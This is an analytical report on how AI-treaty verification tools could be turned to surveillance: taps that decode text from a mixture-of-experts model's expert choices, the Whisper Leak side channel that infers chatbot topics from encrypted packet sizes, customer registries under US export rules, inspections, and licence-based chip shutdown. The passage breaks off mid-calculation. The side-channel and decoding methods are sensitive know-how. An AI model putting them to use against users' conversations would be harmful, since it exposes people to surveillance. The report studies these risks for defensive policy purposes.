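A network tap copies or inspects the data on a cable and can reveal three kinds of information. Content is the message itself, such as a user's question or the numbers that chips exchange during training. Metadata describes the message: its sender, receiver, time and size. A traffic fingerprint is a pattern in the metadata that an observer has learned to associate with, for example, a website or a topic of conversation. Fingerprints can still be recognized in encrypted traffic because much of the metadata stays visible. Engineers also use "fingerprint" for a short code that lets someone check later whether data has changed, which can serve as a safeguard.

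The taps that Baker and colleagues describe would intercept data passing between AI chips, including the programs the chips run, to check that a cluster did only the work its operator declared. They want the analysis to be confidential because it goes beyond metadata. The taps still need development.

Even a tap that recorded only which chips exchanged data might reveal text. Many language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. Operators often spread the experts over several chips, so the traffic may show which experts handled a token. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, gave a decoding program only the list of experts chosen by the open model gpt-oss-20b, and the program recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages.

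So much gets through because a model's choice of experts can carry far more information than is needed to identify a token. At each of its 24 layers, gpt-oss-20b chooses four experts out of 32, which can be done in 35,960 ways. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices for one token can carry at most 206 bits of information, while picking one token out of the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes only about 18 bits.

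They did not obtain the list of experts from a tap, but assumed that the observer already had it. They also trained their program on the same model it was decoding, and did not systematically test long texts. It is therefore still a conjecture that an observer could read users' conversations from the cables between chips, but it is plausible enough that Nuriyev and Kulp would protect the list as carefully as the text.

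### Whisper Leak

Researchers have already shown that they can infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from traffic outside the data center. Chatbots usually send their answers a little at a time, so that users can start reading immediately. Ordinary web encryption conceals the words in each piece but adds only a small constant to its length:

encrypted size = original size + constant

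An observer therefore sees a series of sizes and pauses. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this series reveals the topic of a user's question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, then trained programs to recognize the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone. They tested the programs on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

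Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the program flags. Of the 28 models, 17 scored above 98% on a measure that combines the two. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, 17 models would have 100% precision at recall of 5 to 20%.

Suppose an observer sees ten million conversations, 1,000 of them about money laundering. At 20% recall and 100% precision, the program flags 200 of those 1,000 and no others. It did much worse on some other models. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent dozens of tokens at a time, finding 50 real cases would have meant flagging about 12,500 conversations.

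McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that the projected 100% needs caution. If a program wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 100,000, the error would probably not appear in a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. In real traffic, that error rate would make about a third of the alerts wrong, even at 20% recall. The experiment also covered only one topic, and real traffic is more varied. However, more training data improved the results, and a patient observer could watch the same user over several conversations.

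McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defenses in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece to make its size less informative. In a test on a model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or thought that attacks despite these defenses were probably impractical with current methods, but that better methods could change this.

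They also tested two other defenses. Sending tokens in groups of five protected most models well but lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3% but required two to three times as much traffic.

### A tap at the data center's border

McDonald and Bar Or considered observers such as an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. A tap where a data center's cables meet the public internet could capture similar traffic for every user of a chatbot hosted there. Nobody has reported testing the method at such a point. If a relay company passes messages between users and the data center, the tap may record only the relay's address, with many conversations mixed together.

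The risk of surveillance depends heavily on what the tap stores. To check a limit on the data entering and leaving a group of chips, a verifier needs totals. Per-minute totals would combine thousands of conversations and lose the individual packet sizes and the pauses between packets that Whisper Leak depends on. A tap that recorded every packet would preserve them, and the host state could later search the record for topics unrelated to the treaty.

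The tap might supply only a probable topic and an internet address, which could belong to a household, an office or a service that hides its customers' addresses. To identify a person, officials would need the internet provider's subscriber records, as with a chip's address, or the chatbot company's account records. If the company also keeps the conversations, an official who can demand them does not need to guess the topic. Fingerprinting would be most useful before officials request records, for choosing a few hundred accounts to investigate out of millions. Low recall would be little obstacle, because a government looking for some critics to prosecute does not have to find them all.

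The table lists the most sensitive inference from each source and how far experiments support it.

| Sensor | Compliance use | Most sensitive inference | Demonstrated or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on a row or building | Compare power use with declared jobs | When a particular tenant ran a large job, and its rough size | Conjecture for shared rows; needs the operator's rental records |
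| Fast current probe on one chip | Tell training, serving and non-AI work apart | What type of work a tenant is doing | Demonstrated on one H200 by Gargiulo and Kulp; untested on a shared row |
| Chip telemetry | Detect training | A tenant's line of business, or the start of a rival's training run | Training detection demonstrated by Rahman and Tajdari; the business inference is conjecture |
| Workload log with account numbers | Add up each customer's computation | Which customer trained a model, when, and at what scale | Feasible with existing records, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*; use by a host state under a treaty is conjecture |
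| Tap between chips | Check that a cluster did only its declared work | The text of users' conversations | Decoding demonstrated on short texts by Nuriyev and Kulp; obtaining the expert choices from a tap is conjecture |
| Tap at the data center's border | Check limits on data flow | The topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation | Demonstrated for one topic by McDonald and Bar Or, before providers added defenses; use at a border tap and naming the user are conjecture |

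## Registries of cloud customers

Power readings and chip telemetry identify a tenant only when someone can match them with a name. A customer registry, which records who rents computing power, provides that name. Banks have long kept similar files under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify who is behind an account before moving money for it. Researchers proposed the same for computing power in 2023, and since January 2026 the United States has made customer checks a condition of some sales of AI chips abroad. These export rules show what happens when one government makes companies in another country identify their customers, although they are not a treaty.

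### How a registry works

A complete scheme has five parts:

1. **Identity check.** Before opening an account, the operator asks for the customer's name, address and documents, and verifies them.
2. **Beneficial owner.** If the customer is a company, the operator finds out who owns or controls it. Under the American banking rule, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), a bank must identify everyone who holds at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. It records each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number.
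3. **Usage threshold.** The operator adds up how much computing the customer uses and compares the total with a legal limit.
4. **Report.** If the total is over the limit, the operator tells a government agency who the customer is and what the job was.
5. **Retention.** The operator keeps the file for some years so that investigators can look back.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out the idea in a 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted a threshold that would cover developers of the most capable models, exclude other customers, and change with the technology. They also pointed out that a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a chipmaker can't take back a chip it has sold.

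The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal was much broader. It would have required American cloud companies to run customer identification programs like those of banks and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). One target was foreign resellers, which generally didn't record their own customers' identities. Only the reporting requirement, not the identity check, had anything like a threshold.

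For each foreign customer, the company would have kept a name, postal and email addresses, a phone number, payment details, and the IP address and time of every visit to the account. The department could have seen all this on demand. CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington, objected in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that American law forbids companies to disclose such details without a subpoena or other legal process. It also pointed out that a company could not tell which customers were foreign without asking its American customers for proof too. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

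Washington then used export controls, which apply to anyone who wants the chips. An October 2024 program offered foreign data centers faster access to chips if they passed a review that might require detailed information about their customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host government also had to give security assurances. In May 2025 BIS, the agency that enforces these controls, warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that trained models for Chinese firms was a "red flag", according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

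### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions. Several conditions concern the Chinese recipient's own customers.

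The exporter must obtain, and give to BIS, a description of how the recipient checks its customers to prevent remote access by military, intelligence and other barred users. If the recipient will rent the chips out, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The recipient may not transfer a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application without BIS's agreement.

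The list has no usage threshold, so it would seem to include even a customer in China who intended to rent one chip for an afternoon. Since a Chinese cloud company's customers are mostly in China, the list could include nearly everyone the company expected to serve with those chips. The rule does not specify which details the list must give about each user.

The customer gives the names to the Chinese company, which passes them to the exporter, which submits them to BIS and the other American agencies that review the application. BIS can check the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule also refers to the five-year retention period for export records. It does not limit what the Chinese company may do with its own copy, or who in China may ask for it.

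A US rule meant to keep American chips away from the Chinese military gives a company in China a reason to list the people and firms that will use them. Chinese authorities could then demand the list from the company. There is no public evidence that they have, and they may not need to, because the company's billing records probably contain most of the names. But the list made for the US is already sorted by chip, and the company has the US government's approval to make it.

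### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule of November 2026 targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad, often in Southeast Asia. BIS put it into force on 19 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data center outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

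BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is a TPP of 12 million, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts into 758 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low, at less than half of what an abandoned 2025 rule let a customer import without a licence.

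The limit applies to what restricted companies rent, but the checks cover all the data center's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a chip seller must get enough information about the data center's checks to show whether persons based in China or the other listed places own or control "any data center customers". If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. A data center that wants chips therefore has a strong reason to investigate every customer, since it can only prove that a customer isn't Chinese-owned by finding out who owns it.

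The checks can also reach people who have no account with the data center. If a start-up in Singapore rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the rule covers that arrangement too, so the data center needs to know about the client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that data centers may have to rewrite their contracts to get this information from customers. Data centers already supplying large amounts of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

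Sellers must keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For shipments to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, they do not need a licence if they send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users. These reports identify who receives the chips but not everyone who rents time on them.

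Nvidia itself now requires its partners to provide 51% of their services to clients who aren't Chinese, according to a CNBC report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. To show that they comply, partners have to sort their clients by nationality.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill that would clearly extend BIS's authority to remote access. But even if a court struck down the rule, data centers in Malaysia would still have the ownership files they had already collected.

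The table compares the proposal with the two export rules. The last column is an inference for both rules, since neither gives the host government the records.

| Measure | What companies record | Who keeps it | Who may see it under the measure | How a host government could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Foreign customers' names, contact and payment details, internet addresses and times of access | American cloud companies | Commerce Department, on demand | The United States was the host, so the proposal itself gave access |
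| January 2026 rule | Intended remote users linked to China and seven other places; the recipient's checking procedures | The Chinese recipient, the exporter and BIS | BIS and other reviewing American agencies | Chinese authorities could demand the recipient's copy |
| November 2026 rule | The data center's customer checks, including ownership and control | The data center and the chip seller | BIS | The country where the data center stands could demand the data center's copy |

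The two export rules give the national authorities of China or Malaysia no formal part in the collection. A treaty registry would probably remove this obstacle for the host state, because its own authority would be the natural place to send the reports.

### Whom a threshold would put on file

A limit on training needs some record of who is responsible for each large run, since power meter readings don't show whether two jobs belong to the same developer. Supporters of registries add that a high threshold would leave nearly everyone out, though that depends on how high it is set.

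The figures below compare the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with the older American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They are illustrative and assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, and rents for $3 an hour. Rental prices vary, and at $6 an hour every cost would double.

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600)

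| Size of run | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Status in the MIRI draft | Typical customer at this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 6,900 | $21,000 | Approval and monitoring begin | A university group or small firm |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $2.1 million | Ban begins | A well-funded start-up or a national laboratory |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $210 million | A hundred times over the ban | A frontier developer |

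The argument for high thresholds is convincing at 10²⁶ FLOP, because only a few companies can spend $200 million on one training run, and most of them are already well known. But a research group with sixteen chips could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a registry with that threshold would include academic laboratories, small language-technology companies and perhaps a political party with a technical staff. Its files could also be more revealing than a bank's, because Scher and colleagues would have inspectors verify that each approved run uses only permitted training methods.

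Even this lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is far above what most users need. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²² FLOP could train a model with nine billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A newspaper that adapted an existing seven-billion-parameter model to 100 million tokens of its archive would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/2,400 of the threshold. This would take three chip-hours and cost $9.

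However, a reporting threshold keeps small customers out of the government's file but not the operator's. A developer could open a hundred accounts under different company names, do just under 10²² FLOP of training on each, and move the unfinished model from one account to the next. The full run would reach nearly 10²⁴ FLOP without any account exceeding the threshold. To catch this, operators would have to check who owns accounts below the threshold and compare those owners with account owners at other cloud companies. Stricter enforcement against evasion would therefore require identifying more small customers.

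Who is listed also depends on how the operator measures use. Chip-hours are easy to take from a bill, but they don't distinguish training from other work. One chip rented around the clock for a year comes to 8,760 chip-hours, which is over the 6,900 in the table. A registry that used chip-hours as a stand-in for training would therefore list a clinic or newsroom that kept a chatbot running on a single chip. The operator could leave such customers out by classifying their jobs, but it would then have to examine their telemetry, so shortening the list this way would mean learning more about customers.

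The threshold may not stay where the treaty sets it. As algorithms improve, a verifier will want to lower it to keep catching equally capable models, and as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to cross it. Governments can also expand what customers are asked. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by the US Treasury to affirm that banks may ask the owners of corporate customers about their immigration status and permission to work. The ownership checks began as a defense against money laundering. The proposal does not oblige banks to ask, but WilmerHale warns that a later Congress or administration may examine whether banks gave the answers to immigration enforcement.

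### Shi Tao's account

China has already used account records to imprison a journalist. In April 2004 Shi Tao, who worked for a newspaper in Changsha, learned at a staff meeting how the authorities wanted the press to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. He sent his notes from a Yahoo email account to a pro-democracy website in the United States, which published them under a pseudonym.

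Two days later the state security bureau in Beijing asked Yahoo's Chinese office for the account's registration details, login times, internet addresses and emails, and Yahoo complied. According to the court's verdict, which Reporters Without Borders published in 2005, the company's records linked the message to an internet address at Shi's newspaper. Police detained Shi in November 2004, and in April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years for giving state secrets to foreigners. Yahoo said it had followed Chinese law and settled a lawsuit with his family in 2007. Shi left prison in 2013.

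Yahoo kept those records to run its email service, and no treaty or foreign government had asked it to collect them. They were enough to find Shi, whose pseudonym had hidden him from readers. A customer registry would usually be more accurate, because the operator would have checked the name against documents.

It would also be less likely to contain someone like Shi, because people who send email or use a chatbot aren't customers of the data center. The registry would list the company that rents chips to run the chatbot, and officials would still need that company's account records to reach the journalist. The people at direct risk from a compute registry are those who rent chips themselves, such as a group training a model to get around censorship or a newsroom analyzing leaked files on a rented server.

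The security bureau already had the message and needed a name. An official could also start with the names in a registry, pick out the newspapers, unions and foreign-funded charities, and then ask the operators what each had been running.

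## Inspectors, cameras and interviews with staff

Inspections let host-government officials see the machines and hear what the staff say, which they can't do by reading a registry or a meter's output. The officials usually enter the data center as escorts to the foreign inspectors. These visits need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could set up a chip registry, or start interviewing AI developers' staff, in less than a year.

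### From notice to report

Nobody has inspected a data center under an AI treaty, so the visit described here is hypothetical. The site belongs to a private cloud company and has 10,000 declared chips. The steps mostly follow Scher and Thiergart's outline. The rules on escorts and copies come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997.

The verifier first tells the national authority which site it will visit. If the visit is routine, the host state learns almost nothing. If it is a challenge inspection, which a member state requests because it suspects a violation, the host learns that someone has intelligence about that site. Scher and colleagues modeled their draft's challenge inspections on the Convention's. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime "officials from a Party" could inspect any people or vehicles leaving.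 The host is a party to the agreement, so this wording seems to let its own police search staff as they leave.

The operator then produces its inventory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have each country register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its clustered chips and update the register at least every 90 days. The host government would therefore already have the list, and from the inspection it would also learn whether the list is accurate. Its tax office could use that information if the company had understated its equipment.

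Inspectors don't have to count every chip. They can look for a random sample of those on the list, and the chance of noticing a shortfall is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and the chance is nearly the same at a site ten times as large. The official escorting them sees those 300 serial numbers, the layout of the building, and any names on the locked cages where large customers keep their machines. The inspectors should draw the sample themselves, because an official who suggests which racks to open could steer them to a particular customer's machines.

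To stop anyone moving chips between visits, the inspectors put numbered seals on the racks and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The host learns very little from a seal. A camera records who opened which rack and when, but as Baker and colleagues note, data centers already have security cameras, and the host may be able to demand that footage. If the host could also get the treaty cameras' footage, it would gain most where those cameras covered a blind spot or where their footage was kept for longer. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI models could search the footage for violations. A host could repurpose those models to look for one person.

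Finally, the inspectors ask what ran on some of the racks. Baker and colleagues would follow the IAEA's practice of reading the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, which protects the company from the verifier because nothing has to leave the building. But the Convention lets representatives of the inspected state observe everything the inspectors do, and under the same rule an official could read a data center's logs alongside the inspectors. If the inspectors asked the operator to explain an entry, the official would hear the answer, which might include the customer's name.

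Before leaving, inspectors under the Convention give the state their written preliminary findings and copies of the written data they are taking away. This is fair between governments, because a state accused of cheating should see the evidence. At a private data center, however, the host would also get an organized file on the company that it might otherwise have needed a court order to obtain. A treaty could avoid much of this by having the operator escort the inspectors and keep the copies, with the national authority learning only whether the site passed. The host would probably object, since it would be accountable for a site its own officials had not seen.

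### Managed access

The Convention's negotiators worried that inspectors might use a visit to steal secrets, so they created managed access, which lets the inspected state protect things unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random and enter only those. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

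Most of these measures would work in a data center. Staff could cover the names on the cages, turn screens away and let inspectors open only the racks in their random sample. Foreign inspectors would then not learn who the customers were. These restrictions would not apply to the host's officials, since they might be the ones covering the names.

Managed access could even give the host more information. A state that restricts access under the Convention must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' suspicion in some other way. An official who has to show that a locked cage contains nothing forbidden must first find out what is in it, and will ask the operator or the customer. Managed access gives employees no right to withhold anything from the state.

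Government sites would probably be less open to inspectors than private ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at facilities that matter to national security, partly because intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centers. A security service could therefore keep most inspectors out of its own computer rooms, even while other officials escorted them through a private company's.

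### Interviews with staff

Interviews test whether a company's declarations match what its employees know. An engineer who has spent six months on a training run will notice if the company has not declared it, and employees who agree to lie may contradict one another.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff at a site, but only with representatives of the state present. In 2002 the UN Security Council went further in Iraq and gave its weapons inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, reported in January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. All said they would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present. Blix also said that officials had clearly intimidated some witnesses in earlier interviews. Investigators later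 found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, so the refusals were poor evidence of hidden weapons. They do show that a right to private interviews is of little use if people are afraid to accept one or have orders not to.

Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, allowing each researcher's home state to oversee the interviews "to ensure no misconduct". This concern is reasonable, because an interviewer from a rival power might try to recruit the researcher or extract trade secrets. However, a researcher who knew about a hidden cluster would have to describe it in front of the government that was hiding it. That government would also hear anything the researcher said about colleagues.

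Other proposals exclude the home state from the interviews. The companion draft has an international agency conduct them and makes no provision for the home state to oversee them. Scher and Thiergart want neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the questions in advance, so that the employer can later learn from its staff whether an interviewer pressed them for secrets. That would expose a prying inspector without a minder present, but it also gives the employer a reason to question everyone who was interviewed, and a host state could ask the employer for the answers. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid but decline to recommend developing them, because of the potential for abuse.

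### Files on researchers

The draft by Scher and colleagues would create records about people who may never have used a monitored chip. Its Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Such research includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and ways of training a model outside monitored sites. An international division would classify each activity as banned or controlled. Governments would monitor controlled research and would have to prevent banned research, including by forbidding people to fund, teach or publish it.

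Article IX sets out how to check this. Each country would have a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the restricted topics and punishes violations. The table lists the records the two articles would produce. Where the articles don't say who would keep a record, the last column gives the most likely keeper.

| Record | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Researchers and organizations working near restricted topics | The host's domestic agency |
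| Controlled research projects | The host state, which makes them available to the international division |
| Accidental discoveries of restricted methods | The domestic agency, which shares the reports with the division |
| Researchers' jobs and whereabouts | Probably the domestic agency as well as the division, since member states must assist |
| Interviews | The American and Chinese interviewers, and the home state if it oversees them |
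| Observations by auditors placed inside high-risk organizations | The United States and China, which supply the auditors |

The number of people on file would depend on what counts as working near a restricted topic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They add that states willing to pay for it could also monitor semiconductor engineers, and that the main hardware companies have about a million employees, though few are core technical staff. The international body could change the categories later, so a researcher could become subject to monitoring without changing jobs.

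The domestic agency would keep the list and impose the penalties. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent, as a template for severe penalties. A government that wanted to watch a particular computer scientist could classify the person's work as close to a restricted topic. For some critics, that classification might be accurate. For example, a group that distrusts the large cloud companies might want to train a model on many small computers in different places, and the draft restricts research into such methods.

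Article IX also requires that reports to the agreement's governing council keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one model, a rule common among intelligence services that bars anyone from passing on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. They note that the rule can apply even to oversight bodies. The rule would protect the host agency's files from outsiders, including those who might investigate how the agency used them.

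A gentler example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment and as a sign that incentives can complement penalties. An organization that pays people for their research will know where they work through the funding, so it doesn't have to follow them.

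### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower needs to reach the verifier without the host finding out, which is hard in a country that watches its citizens closely. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messaging and anonymous browsing don't help someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer the state has already compromised. They suggest that the company regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that nobody stood out. Employees could check their employer's declarations on a computer there, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen.

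This would make it difficult to tell who had talked, but the verifier's next inspection might reveal the source. Suppose 60 employees visit the office in March, and in April inspectors go straight to an undeclared cluster in a basement that only six of them could enter. The host has narrowed its list of suspects from 60 to six without intercepting a message. The verifier could wait a few months or inspect other places first as cover. But the draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year, so inspections made as cover would leave fewer for investigating real suspicions.

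On paper, that draft protects whistleblowers well. It would prohibit retaliating against them or revealing their identities without authorization. Confidentiality contracts could not prevent them from reporting, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and Thiergart also propose asylum, along with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

Two other provisions weaken these protections. Each country would set up its own reporting channel, connected to the international one, so an employee who used the domestic channel to report the government might be sending the report to that same government. The draft also requires the coalition's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this would send an American engineer's report about a secret American project to the US government.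 This requirement conflicts with the duty to protect identities, and Article X does not settle which provision prevails. The companion draft's article on whistleblowers has no such requirement.

### Inspectors as witnesses

Foreign inspectors might also restrain a host government, since officials may behave better when outsiders are watching. Some evidence for this comes from Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which the political scientist Susan Hyde studied. International observers visited polling stations in a nearly random pattern, and in the first round the incumbent's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at the stations they visited. This suggests that their presence discouraged fraud.

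Election observers go where the fraud takes place, and their job is to report it. Treaty inspectors in a data center would see the police raid a customer's cage or lead a technician away, but not an official in the capital copying their findings for the security service. Under both drafts, they could pass on only information pertinent to the agreement, and it isn't clear that a misused customer list would qualify. Mistreatment of a whistleblower would qualify, because both drafts make it a violation.

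The host would also have some control over who inspects it, since both drafts require its approval of the inspectors on a challenge inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires consensus on the governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The companion draft requires only a majority of a 15-member council.

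To protect detainees, the International Committee of the Red Cross asks to visit all of them, talk to them in private and come back to check on them. AI inspectors would need similar rights, and a duty to report misuse of the inspection itself, before employees could count on them for protection.

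## Chip licences as a means of punishing disfavored firms

An inspector who finds a violation can report it but can't stop the machines, so some researchers propose building a control into the chips. A chip would slow down or stop unless it had an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Licences would make stolen chips useless and let governments halt AI development in an emergency. They would also give whoever issues them, or merely passes them on, a way to hurt a particular company. No government is known to license AI chips in this way.

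### How a chip licence works

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposed offline licensing, in which a chip's performance would fall to 1% of normal when its licence ran out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that chipmakers could deliver by updating firmware, the low-level software built into a device. His chips would stop completely. The process has five steps:

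1. The chip has a permanent identification number and a copy of the regulator's public key. That key can check the regulator's signature but can't forge it.
2. The owner sends the regulator the numbers of its chips and asks for licences.
3. For each chip, the regulator signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
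4. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file is meant for it, and rejects any licence it has already used. It then adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter goes down with every tick. At zero the chip halts until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 running at a normal speed of 1.75 billion cycles a second would use these up in about six and a half days. A 30-day licence would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The chip doesn't have to be online, because the owner can collect the numbers and load the licences by hand.

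An owner might stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could prevent this by demanding signed proof from each chip that it has used its old licences before they issue more. This would stop cheats from stockpiling, but it would also leave honest firms without a reserve if a renewal came late.

### Three designs and what exists of them

Firmware is vulnerable to physical attack, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would control an essential task, such as addition or data routing, and would need its own licence to keep working. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion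 transistors.

The blocks work as a dead-man's switch, stopping a chip when its licence renewal fails to arrive. They have to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a smuggled chip in a shielded room. The same design lets an official shut down a lawful owner's data center by not renewing its chip licences.

The third design, flexHEG (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts the controls in a separate guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing this processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it could read everything going in and out. With some firmware, it could only help the owner prove how the chip had been used. With other firmware, it could block forbidden work or require a licence for computations above a certain size. It might also block the chip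 unless the owner installed an approved update about every three months.

| Design | What stops the chip | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware | The chip's own firmware, when the counter reaches zero | Some of the security features; no known licensing system for AI chips |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of small circuits, each with its own counter | A design only |
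| flexHEG | A separate processor, under rules or licences | A design that could reuse some existing security components |

Some of the technology needed for chip licensing is already in commercial use. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 checks its firmware's signature and rejects older versions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand, through which customers bought licences to unlock certain functions of Intel's chips. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards.

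Estimates of when a full system could be ready vary widely. Petrie thought in 2024 that the firmware version might be in use within a year. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to spread. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect chips with built-in flexHEG hardware to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

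These estimates partly reflect the security a treaty needs against a hostile government that might attack the chips with lasers and voltage spikes. As with telemetry, a government could still control its own firms with a system too weak to resist such attacks, because a firm that tampered with its chips would give the government a much better reason to punish it.

### Hurting a firm without banning it

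Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider licences issued by the government of the country where the chips are used. They acknowledge that this would give the government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. A national authority that only relayed licences from an international body would have some of the same power, since it could delay passing on a valid licence.

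Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips on 30-day licences. It criticizes the government, and its next renewal arrives two weeks after the old licences run out. The authority says that it is short of staff. The loss in computing time is:

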